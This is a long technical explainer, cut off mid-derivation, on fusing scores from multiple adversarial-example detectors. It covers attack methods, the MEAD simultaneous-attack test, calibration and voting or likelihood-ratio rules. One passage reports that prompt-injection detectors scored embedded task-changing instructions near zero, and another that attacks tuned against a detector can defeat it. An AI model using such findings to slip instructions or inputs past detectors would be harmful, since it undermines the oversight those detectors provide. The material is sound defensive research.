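# Combining the confidence scores of several adversarial-example detectors into one decision

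## Adversarial examples, detectors and the test of simultaneous attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, get it wrong. Most of the research concerns images. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, show a picture of a stop sign that a neural network labels correctly with 99.85% confidence. After a change too small to notice, the same network labels it a 120 km/h sign with 99.91% confidence. An adversarial-example detector is a separate program that judges whether an input is adversarial or natural (unaltered). It usually gives a score from 0 to 1, the probability that the input is adversarial. Detectors tend to catch some attacks and miss others, so a defender may run a pool of several detectors and then need a combining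 rule to turn their scores for one input into a single score.

"Slightly" here means that the distance between the original and the altered image stays below a budget, ε. Researchers mainly use three norms to measure that distance. Suppose an attacker changes two pixel values, one by 0.3 and one by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L1 norm adds up the changes and gives 0.7. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, and gives 0.5. The L∞ norm takes the largest single change, 0.4, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, provided each change stays below the budget. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. An L1 budget of 40, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image, comes to about 0.013 per value, which is less than an L∞ budget of 0.03 allows.

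Many attacks use the classifier's gradient to find their alteration. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the classifier's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. All three need the classifier's weights, whereas black-box attacks need only its outputs. The Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and keeps those that raise the error.

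### Detecting attacks and resisting them

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the classifier's training data so that it learns to classify such inputs correctly. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) estimate in *Feature Squeezing* that this takes at least twice the resources of ordinary training, because the attacks have to be generated and the classifier retrained on them. Other drawbacks also remain. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *Learning to Verify* that the protection may depend on which attacks the training included, and that retraining may lower accuracy on natural inputs.

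A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and refuses suspicious inputs. The operator can then warn a user, fall back to a safe action or block a client who keeps sending attacks. However, detectors raise false alarms on natural inputs and need some extra computation. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) directly compares a separate detector with adversarial training and reports that the detector cut the share of successful attacks to about 5 to 8%, a lower share than with adversarial training, but required one more model query per input.

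*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to attacks at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. Given an input altered by less than ε/2, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, then outputs the label that the underlying classifier gives that point. The search succeeds because the unaltered input is one such point. Every candidate lies within ε of the unaltered input, where the detector rejects anything the underlying classifier gets wrong, so an accepted point has the right label. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the proof provides a sanity check on published claims. For 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known.

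### Two kinds of detector

Supervised detectors learn from both natural and attacked inputs. The most important example for pools is NSS. Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Natural Scene Statistics for Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*. NSS does not use the classifier it protects. For each pixel, it subtracts the average brightness of the neighbourhood and divides by the local spread. In a natural photograph, the resulting values form a roughly bell-shaped histogram, which adversarial changes distort. Two numbers describe the histogram's shape and another sixteen describe the products of neighbouring values in four directions, giving eighteen numbers per image. In the 2021 version, Kherchouche and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard two-way classifier, on these numbers from 1,000 natural images and 1,000 images attacked with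 PGD.

Unsupervised detectors are trained only on natural inputs. The simplest to describe is feature squeezing, which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still uses as a baseline. The method makes simplified copies of an image, with fewer colour levels or with each pixel smoothed towards its neighbours, and runs the classifier on the original and the copies. The predictions should be much the same for a natural image, but they often differ for an adversarial one because the simplification removes the carefully made alteration. The score is the L1 distance between the class probabilities for the original and those for the copy, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 2 (full confidence in different classes). If there are several copies, the method keeps the largest distance. Halving the score gives a number between 0 and 1, though not necessarily a well-founded probability.

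On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Xu and colleagues caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples overall in 2017 while flagging 4.9% of natural images. The same configuration caught every example from the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that works, but only 55% of those from BIM and 21% from FGSM.

### From scores to verdicts, and how to grade them

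A detector flags inputs whose scores exceed a threshold and passes the rest. A defender can choose the threshold without seeing any attacks. Xu and colleagues chose a value that at most 5% of natural training images exceed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) similarly use the 95th percentile of natural scores, but calculate a separate threshold for each class that the classifier predicts.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers mostly evaluate the scores themselves, using two measures. AUROC is the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FPR at 95% TPR is the share of natural inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial ones.

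A detector might give five natural images scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60, and four adversarial images scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90. The adversarial images score higher than 3, 4, 5 and 5 of the natural ones, which is 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 85%. To catch at least 95% of four adversarial images, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold must be just under 0.30. Two of the five natural images score above that, so the FPR at 95% TPR is 40%. If the lowest adversarial score falls from 0.30 to 0.02, the AUROC drops to 70% and the FPR at 95% TPR rises to 100%. A few very low scores on adversarial inputs can worsen both measures considerably, and the FPR at 95% TPR is more sensitive to them.

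### Several attacks on the same image

Researchers still commonly test a detector against one attack at a time. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD and reports a separate AUROC for each of four other attacks. In one test, *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains on a mixture of attacks but reports results for each attack separately. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) objected in *MEAD* that such tests implicitly assume a known attack strategy. They instead proposed a test of simultaneous attacks, which they call "multi-armed".

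MEAD varies both the attack algorithm and the loss, which is the quantity the attack is designed to maximize within its budget. In the table, q(y|x) is the classifier's probability of class y for the natural image x, and x′ is the altered image.

| Loss | Formula | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy (ACE) | −log q(correct class given x′) | The correct class becomes improbable |
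| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ q(y\|x) log [q(y\|x) / q(y\|x′)] | The prediction moves away from the original one |
| Fisher–Rao (FR) | 2 arccos Σ √(q(y\|x) q(y\|x′)) | The same, with a geometric measure of distance |
| Gini impurity | 1 − √(Σ q(y\|x′)²) | The classifier becomes undecided |

The choice of loss affects where adversarial examples end up. An ACE attack pushes inputs well into the region of a wrong class, whereas a Gini attack leaves them near the boundary between classes. Granese and colleagues used a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points to show that detectors do worse on the type of attack they weren't trained on. A detector trained on ACE attacks was 71% accurate on ACE attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on Gini attacks and 63% accurate on ACE attacks.

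The full test groups attacks by norm and budget. In an L1 group, PGD runs once with each of the four losses, which gives four versions of every image. In most L∞ groups, FGSM, BIM and PGD each run with all four losses, which gives twelve versions. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ group at ε = 0.125 also includes a version from the Square Attack, and the one at ε = 0.3125 includes a version from Carlini–Wagner, so each has thirteen. A few attacks form their own groups, including one that shifts and rotates the image and so has no norm budget.

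MEAD then discards every version that fails to fool the classifier, since it is not an adversarial example. At an L1 budget of 40 on CIFAR-10, an average of 2.8 of the four versions remain per image. The image counts as a successful detection only if the detector flags every remaining version, and otherwise it counts as a false negative. Natural images are scored as usual, with one decision each.

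Suppose four versions of one image survive, and the detector scores them 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four. A test that averaged over attacks would record 75%, but MEAD records a miss. In effect, only the lowest score counts, and an attacker who could try several versions and see which gets through would look for the version with that score.

### How single detectors fared

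Granese and colleagues tested five detectors in 2022: NSS, feature squeezing, LID, KD-BU and MagNet. LID and KD-BU are supervised and examine the classifier's hidden layers. MagNet is unsupervised and relies partly on how well a network trained on natural images can reconstruct the input. The researchers trained the supervised detectors on PGD attacks with a single small L∞ budget and did not retrain them for each new attack. The figures below are averages over the L1, L2, L∞ and no-norm groups. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

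| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | MNIST AUROC | MNIST FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8% | 66.1% | 90.7% | 29.3% |
| Feature squeezing | 66.4% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 71.3% |
| MagNet | 64.6% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 29.8% |
| LID | 64.0% | 81.8% | 85.4% | 41.1% |
| KD-BU | 53.0% | 95.2% | 51.5% | 93.9% |

NSS was the best of the five detectors on CIFAR-10, but catching 95% of the attacked images with it would still have meant rejecting two in three natural images. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' 2017 tests. Those tests used a different classifier and different attacks, so the gap between 95.7% and 66.4% is not all due to the stricter criterion.

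The effect of the criterion is clearer for LID. At an L1 budget of 40, its AUROC was between 83.8% and 93.3% when Granese and colleagues tested the four losses one by one, but 54.9%, barely above guessing, when they tested all four together. A detector can do well on each loss and poorly on all four together if it misses different images for different losses. If it caught each version of an image 90% of the time, with independent misses, it would catch all four versions 66% of the time and all twelve only 28% of the time. If it missed the same images every time, it would still catch all the versions 90% of the time. MagNet was close to this last case. Its average AUROC in the L∞ groups was 79 to 80% on single losses and 78.0% on all of them together.

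A single attack can also be enough to give a detector a poor result for a whole group. NSS had an AUROC of 83.0% in the L∞ group with the smallest budget. In the group that includes the Square Attack, it had 9.4%, so it nearly always gave the attacked image a lower score than the natural one. The figure was also 9.4% for each loss taken separately, and the Square Attack is the only version common to all those tests. NSS's performance on the other twelve versions made no difference to the result.

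Two features of the test complicate comparisons. The L∞ groups contain three times as many versions as the L1 groups, which by itself makes them harder. The discarding rule also sometimes makes MEAD look milder than a single-loss test. Feature squeezing averaged 73.5% on Gini attacks in the L1 groups but 75.4% under MEAD. This is because the Gini test drops an image when the Gini attack fails on it, while MEAD keeps the image if another version fools the classifier.

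### Why pool

Different detectors are weak against different attacks. At the L1 budget of 40, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 99.0% against ACE, KL and Fisher–Rao attacks but 71.4% against Gini attacks. LID did best against Gini attacks, with 93.3%, and about nine points worse against the others. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) reports sharper contrasts among four small networks, each trained on PGD attacks made with one of the four losses. Against one PGD attack with the Fisher–Rao loss, the detector trained on Gini attacks caught 0% of the adversarial images. Against an FGSM attack with the same loss, the other three did poorly, and the ACE detector did worst. Running all four improves the chance that at least one gives an attacked image a high score, but this helps only if the combining rule does not let the scores of the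 detectors that missed the attack outweigh it.

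## Why two correct verdicts can carry very different confidence

A detector's verdict depends only on which class, adversarial or natural, it gives the higher probability, but rules that combine scores use the probabilities themselves. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in an appendix to *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, point out that the probabilities can differ greatly between two inputs that a detector classifies correctly. They offered this as a possible explanation for why their pool of four small detectors was slightly less accurate than its best member against one PGD attack. They also suspected their optimiser's settings, but tested neither explanation.

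### What a threshold discards

Suppose that a detector is calibrated, so that 60% of the inputs it scores at 0.60 really are adversarial, and that adversarial and natural inputs are equally common. A score s then corresponds to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detector's evidence is for an adversarial input than for a natural one:

s / (1 − s) = P(evidence given adversarial) / P(evidence given natural)

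A score of 0.60 gives a ratio of 1.5, and a score of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99. With a threshold of 0.5, both inputs get the same verdict. The difference matters most when attacks are rare. If one input in 100 is adversarial, the odds of an attack before any evidence are 1 to 99. A ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of an attack to only 1.5%, while a ratio of 99 raises it to 50%.

A verdict still provides some evidence. If a detector flags 80% of adversarial inputs and 10% of natural ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. But that ratio is the same for every flagged input, so it overstates the evidence from a score of 0.60 and understates the evidence from a score of 0.99.

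Engineers who combine readings from several sensors face the same choice. The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) concludes that sending graded values typically works better than sending yes-or-no decisions, and that sending a few bits per sensor is a compromise when bandwidth is limited. In a two-source example from *Deterministic Bayesian Information Fusion and the Analysis of its Performance* (2013), the expected loss was 0.355 when the final rule received the sources' full outputs and 0.579 when it received only their hard decisions. That calculation assumes known probability distributions, which a defender facing an unfamiliar attack does not have.

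### Why scores differ

Two correct verdicts can carry different confidence because one input lies farther from the detector's decision boundary, which is the set of inputs it scores at exactly 0.5. Many detectors calculate the log-odds z, which is zero on the boundary, and convert it to a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A score of 0.60 corresponds to z = 0.41 and a score of 0.99 to z = 4.60. A small change to the image that lowers z by 0.5 would reverse the first verdict but not the second.

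Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured something similar for ordinary image classifiers using the margin, which is the winning class's lead over the runner-up in the classifier's raw outputs. They proved that a change to the image can alter the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times the resulting shift in the raw outputs. In 84 runs, predictions with a margin above a threshold based on typical shifts were correct 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest.

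**Size of the perturbation.** Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. Granese and colleagues trained the NSS detector on PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.03125 and tested it on PGD attacks with various L2 budgets. With the ACE loss, its AUROC was 49.5% at a budget of 0.125, 68.3% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 2. AUROC measures how often attacked images score above natural ones, but not by how much.

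However, larger perturbations can be harder to detect. The AUROC of NSS against FGSM with the Fisher–Rao loss rose from 96.8% at an L∞ budget of 0.03125 to 99.6% at 0.0625, then fell to 84.9% at 0.5. At that largest budget, the FPR at 95% TPR was 100%, so at least one attacked image in twenty scored below practically every natural image.

**Mismatch between training and test attacks.** A detector learns what separates natural inputs from the attacks in its training data, and other attacks may lack those features. In the clearest case, the detector trained on Gini attacks caught none of the images from a Fisher–Rao attack. The budget used in training also affects detection. Granese and colleagues retrained all four members of their pool at different L∞ budgets and measured the AUROC of the combined score. In the table, each L∞ column is a group of twelve simultaneous attacks, and DeepFool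 is an attack that looks for a small change just enough to cross the classifier's boundary.

| Training budget | L∞ attacks, 0.03125 | L∞ attacks, 0.25 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.125 | 82.3% | 95.9% | 81.9% |
| 0.5 | 64.1% | 91.6% | 56.3% |

Training on small alterations worked best against DeepFool and poorly against large L∞ attacks. Matching the training budget to the test budget did not always give the best results. At a test budget of 0.03125, the pool trained at 0.125 did better than the one trained at 0.03125.

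Training can make a network overconfident or underconfident. It usually rewards the network for raising the probability of the right answer, even on examples the network already classifies correctly. This can push scores towards 0 and 1 without making the verdicts more accurate. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that the output probabilities of modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Stopping training early can instead leave a network underconfident. Kalita and Singh trained the last layer of one classifier for only 50 steps, and it was then right 79.3% of the time with an average confidence of 25.5%. The fully trained version was right 92.1% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%.

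### Calibration under attack

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups inputs by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of adversarial inputs, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An attack can increase this error without changing any verdicts. *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, notes that a model may stay correct under attack while becoming arbitrarily over- or underconfident.

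*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacked a detector of AI-generated images. The detector's AUROC fell only from 99.7% to 93.8%, but the share of generated images that it classified as real rose from 1.0% to 35.6%. Its scores still ranked most images correctly, but many attacked images scored below the threshold. The calibration error under attack was 0.24 or 0.25, depending on which part of the image the researchers altered.

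More detailed measurements exist for detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a language model. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three such detectors on several kinds of attack. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 gave an average score of 0.94 to jailbreak prompts, which resemble its training data. Its average score was 0.003 for instructions that were embedded in a document and changed the model's task without any harmful wording. Differences among image detectors have the same cause, a mismatch between training and test attacks, but may not be as extreme.

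Biswas also shows that a detector can have a low calibration error overall and still give attacks low scores. When the embedded instructions contained scams or misinformation, the same detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over attacks alone. The second figure is the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, so it does not by itself prove miscalibration. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a detector that gave every input a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but have an error of 0.928 on the attacks.

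A calibrated score depends on how common attacks are in the data used to calibrate it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 corresponds to a score of 0.90 if half the inputs are adversarial, but 0.50 if one in ten is. Two calibrated detectors can therefore give different scores for equally strong evidence.

Biswas also found that when the three detectors missed an attack, they gave "not an attack" an average probability of at least 99%. A high average is expected here, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had a score below 0.028. The averages over all attacks are better evidence because they do not depend on the threshold.

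### The classifier's own confidence

The attacked classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its predicted class, such as "120 km/h sign", and is separate from a detector's score. Many attacks directly raise the probability of a wrong class, so low confidence is not a reliable warning of an attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a baseline classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 63.77% under a 100-step PGD attack. Adding a module that strengthens or weakens the network's internal signals changed this average to 87.23% or 43.78%, depending on the module's setting.

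Kalita and Singh also tested how well confidence separates natural from attacked images. They ran a ten-step PGD attack on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 500 images in each of three runs per classifier. They compared confidence with three other signals:

- The consistency score uses six mild changes to the image: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, noise, more contrast, blur and JPEG compression. Half of the score is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and the other half depends on how little the confidence moves.
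- The Mahalanobis score measures how far the classifier's internal features lie from those typical of a class, allowing for their normal spread.
- Embedding drift measures how far the internal features move under the six changes.

The table gives the AUROC for each L∞ budget.

| Signal | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Consistency score | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
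| Mahalanobis score | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Embedding drift | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

At the largest budget, the classifier was more confident about the attacked image than the natural one in nearly 98% of pairs. A defender could reverse the rule and treat high confidence as suspicious, but the AUROC would drop from 97.7% at this budget to 63.0% at the smallest. The reversed rule would also work poorly against Gini attacks, which leave the classifier undecided.

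Confidence works much better without an attack. When Kalita and Singh used it to find ordinary mistakes on natural images, its AUROC was 87.6% across 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 81.9% for the consistency score. It fails under PGD because the attack manipulates the same quantity the defender measures.

In the other rows, the Mahalanobis score improved as the attack budget grew, while the consistency score got worse, perhaps because stronger attacks push images so far into the wrong class that mild changes no longer bring them back. These attacks took no account of the detector. When Kalita and Singh also rewarded the attack for keeping predictions stable, the consistency score's AUROC fell to as little as 9% at a budget of 4/255, although only 6% of those attacks still changed the classifier's prediction.

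Some detectors use the classifier's outputs. The four small networks of Granese and colleagues take its raw output for each class as input, and they can learn in training to treat certain patterns of high confidence as suspicious. However, their scores still depend on outputs that the attack has altered. NSS avoids this particular dependence by using only the image.

### Turning a distance into a probability

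Many detectors start with a measurement that is not a probability, such as feature squeezing's distance between two sets of class probabilities. To convert it into a probability, a developer collects inputs known to be natural or adversarial and fits a function from each measurement to the share of inputs with that measurement that are adversarial. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), which covers cybersecurity threat scores, requires this function to be monotone, meaning that a larger measurement never gives a lower probability.

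A common choice is Platt scaling, which converts a distance d into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(ad + b)) and fits a and b to the data. Suppose feature squeezing gives a distance of 1.2. Halving it would give a score of 0.60, but Platt scaling with a = 5 and b = −2.5 gives 0.97. With the same fit, a distance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.50.

Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose five inputs, in order of increasing distance, are natural, adversarial, natural, adversarial and adversarial. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives the five inputs scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The scores of 0 and 1 imply far more certainty than so few examples justify.

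Both methods need adversarial examples, so their probabilities may not hold for other attacks. Capelli and colleagues describe a detector that calculates Mahalanobis distances in several layers and combines them with logistic regression, a version of Platt scaling with several inputs. They treat its results as an upper bound when the fitting and test data come from the same source, and as realistic when the sources differ.

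A developer who has only natural inputs can still work out how unusual a distance is. If only 5% of natural images have a distance of at least 1.2, a distance of 1.2 is some evidence of an attack, but it does not mean that the image is adversarial with probability 0.95. That probability also depends on how common adversarial images are and how often they have a distance that large.

### Why scale matters more in a pool

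Applying a strictly increasing function to a detector's scores changes their values but keeps their order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves. Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it can create ties. In the example with five inputs, the AUROC rises from 83% to 92% because a tie counts as half a correct pair. This gain comes from merging neighbouring scores, not from new information about the inputs, and *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes its limit on the fitting data.

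Rescaling can also change a detector's confidence without changing its verdicts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a positive constant, to two overconfident prompt-injection detectors. This roughly halved their calibration error. But the log-odds kept the same sign, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changed, and the detectors still wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of a set of difficult harmless inputs.

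Rescaling one detector's scores can change how a pool's combined score ranks images, even if that detector's own ranking stays the same. In the example below, detector A ranks the two images correctly and detector B does not. Dividing A's log-odds by three leaves A's ranking and verdicts unchanged but reverses the ranking by the two detectors' average.

| | Adversarial image | Natural image |
|---|---|---|
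| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Detector B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Detector A, rescaled | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The same problem arises when detectors report raw measurements in different units. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (2020) warns that taking the average or maximum of unadjusted scores may favour whichever models produce larger numbers. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, adjust for this using only natural images. They subtract a typical natural-image score from each detector's score, then divide by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of its natural-image scores. The subtraction shifts every image's average score by the same amount, so a new threshold can offset it. The division changes how much each detector contributes, so it can change how the images rank. The adjusted scores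 are comparable in scale but are not probabilities, so they do not directly suit rules that need probabilities, such as the minimax rule.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that the average of several detectors' scores can be uncalibrated even when each detector is calibrated. Recalibrating the average helps only partly, because it cannot recover the information lost in averaging. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.10 have the same average as two scores of 0.50, but the first pair shows sharp disagreement and the second pair provides no evidence either way.

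Calibration matters most for detectors that miss an attack. If half of all inputs are attacks, a calibrated detector with no information about a particular attack would score it 0.50. Averaging that with a score of 0.95 from a detector that recognises the attack gives 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the input. If the first detector gives 0.003 instead, the average is 0.48 and the attack is missed. Even a detector that ranks inputs well can cause this failure. Biswas used a general language model as a fourth detector, and its AUROC on the embedded task-changing instructions was 90.9%, but its average score for them was only 0.008.

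## Voting, averaging and multiplying evidence

The simplest combining rules are fixed formulas that require no training. Different formulas can give very different results for the same scores. Each of the three example pools below has four detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, three detectors in each pool classify the input as natural and one classifies it as adversarial.

- Pool A: 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.99
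- Pool B: 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55
- Pool C: 0.02, 0.45, 0.45, 0.99

Pool A has one strong score and three that are nearly neutral. Pool B has no strong score, and pool C has two that contradict each other.

In the table, n is the number of detectors, sᵢ is the score of detector i, and zᵢ = log[sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ)] is the log-odds of that score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts log-odds back into a probability. The weighted vote and the last two rules assume that natural and adversarial inputs are equally common. The weighted vote also assumes that each detector flags 80% of adversarial inputs and 10% of natural ones.

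| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-detector alarm | Flag if at least one sᵢ > 0.5 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Majority vote | Flag if more than half of the sᵢ > 0.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Weighted vote | σ(sum of the verdicts' log-likelihood ratios) | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Maximum | max sᵢ | 0.990 | 0.550 | 0.990 |
| Median | Middle score, or mean of the middle two | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
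| Mean score | Σsᵢ / n | 0.585 | 0.475 | 0.478 |
| Mean log-odds | σ(Σzᵢ / n) | 0.731 | 0.475 | 0.519 |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | σ(Σzᵢ) | 0.982 | 0.401 | 0.575 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on the combined score, the mean score flags only A, while the last two rules flag A and C. The minimax rule of Granese and colleagues, a weighted average whose weights depend on the input, gives 0.763, 0.500 and 0.511.

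### Counting verdicts

Raising an alarm when any detector flags an input is right if the detectors almost never flag natural inputs, because a single flag is then enough to identify an attack. Otherwise, each extra detector adds false alarms. A majority vote is right if the detectors are equally accurate, make independent errors, and miss attacks at the same rate as they raise false alarms. It misses attacks that only a minority of the detectors flag.

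Both rules flag an input when at least k of n detectors do. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, give the probability of this for independent detectors that each flag an input with probability p:

P(flag) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors out of n. In their example, four detectors each flag 5% of natural inputs and 95% of adversarial ones. The last column of the table below shows a modified example in which only one detector recognises the attack and the other three treat it like a natural input.

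| Flags needed | Natural inputs flagged | Attacks caught if all four recognise them | Attacks caught if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-detector alarm) | 18.5% | 99.999% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 99.95% | 13.6% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.05% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 4 (unanimity) | 0.0006% | 81.5% | 0.01% |

Requiring two flags works very well when every detector recognises the attack, but poorly when only one does. The any-detector alarm catches both kinds of attack but raises many more false alarms. To bring its false-alarm rate down to 5%, the defender would have to raise the thresholds until each detector flagged only 1.3% of natural inputs. If the detectors' measurements follow bell curves, as in the 1987 example, each detector would then catch about 85% of the attacks it recognises instead of 95%.

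### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Votes ignore how strongly each detector's evidence points to an attack. The best way to use that strength follows from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933). Let p₁(e) be the probability of evidence e if the input is adversarial, and p₀(e) its probability if the input is natural. For any permitted false-alarm rate, the rule that catches the most adversarial inputs flags every input whose likelihood ratio p₁(e) / p₀(e) exceeds a threshold t.

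We can see why by comparing this rule with a rival that has the same false-alarm rate. The evidence that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags must cover the same share of natural inputs as the evidence that only the rival flags. If that share is 1%, the likelihood-ratio rule's extra evidence covers more than t × 1% of adversarial inputs, because its ratios are above t. The rival's extra evidence has ratios of at most t, so it covers at most t × 1%, and the rival catches fewer attacks.

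For a pool, the evidence is the full list of scores. Its likelihood ratio is easy to calculate if the detectors are conditionally independent. This means that among natural inputs, one detector's score carries no information about another's, and that the same holds among adversarial inputs. The probability of the whole list is then a product of separate probabilities, so the likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

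log[p₁(s₁, …, sₙ) / p₀(s₁, …, sₙ)] = log Λ₁ + … + log Λₙ

Here Λᵢ is the likelihood ratio of detector i's score, which is sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ) if the detector is calibrated and the classes are equally common. A score of 0.45 has a ratio of 9/11 and a score of 0.99 has a ratio of 99, so the combined ratio for pool A is (9/11)³ × 99 = 54.2, which gives a probability of 54.2 / 55.2 = 0.982. In pool C, the score of 0.02 has a ratio of 1/49, which cancels most of the 99 and leaves a combined ratio of 1.35.

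The 1933 result guarantees the best rule only against one known distribution of adversarial inputs. Neyman and Pearson give the example of testing whether a bell curve is centred on a given value. The best test rejects that value when the sample average is high if the alternative is a higher centre, but when the average is low if the alternative is a lower one. No single test is best against both alternatives, and they wrote that "some further principle must be introduced" in such cases. A defender who faces several kinds of attack has the same problem, because the best rule for one attack may not be the best for another.

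### Weighted votes and what verdicts lose

In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) derived the best rule for combining verdicts from independent detectors. Let Dᵢ be the share of adversarial inputs that detector i flags, and Fᵢ the share of natural inputs it flags. For each detector, the rule adds log(Dᵢ / Fᵢ) to a total if the detector flags the input, or log[(1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − Fᵢ)] if it doesn't.

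With the rates of 80% and 10% used for the example pools, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a pass has a ratio of 0.22. One flag and three passes have a combined ratio of 0.088, which gives the probability of 0.081. A weighted vote can also overrule the majority. If the fourth detector flagged only 0.1% of natural inputs, its flag would have a ratio of 800 and the combined probability would be 0.898. The result would still be the same for all three pools, because the rule uses only the verdicts. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* therefore describes the rule as optimal only with respect to the information that the verdicts retain.

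The rule also requires the detectors' error rates, the prior (how common attacks are) and the harm from each kind of mistake, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out. Fixing a false-alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson did, removes the need for the last two. But the defender still needs Dᵢ, which is unknown for an unfamiliar attack.

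Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated how much a pool of detectors loses by combining verdicts instead of measurements. They compared three versions of their four-detector example. In the middle version, each detector sends one extra bit indicating whether its measurement was far from the threshold.

| Information combined | Natural inputs flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1.4% | 99.95% |
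| Verdicts and one confidence bit each | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Full measurements | 0.10% | 99.98% |

One bit of confidence per detector therefore recovers most of the loss, at least when the detectors are independent and their error rates are known.

They also proved that combining the verdicts of two identical detectors cannot improve on one of them at the same false-alarm rate, but combining three can. A pair can match a single detector's false-alarm rate only by flagging a random half of the inputs on which the two disagree, which also leaves the detection rate unchanged. With the confidence bit, even two detectors did better than one.

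### Counting the prior once

If a share π of the inputs used to calibrate a detector was adversarial, its score includes the prior odds as well as the evidence:

sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ) = [π / (1 − π)] × Λᵢ

Multiplying the odds from n detectors would include the prior odds n times. But the prior describes how common attacks are, and the pool learns nothing new about that from each extra detector. The correct combined log-odds therefore remove all but one copy:

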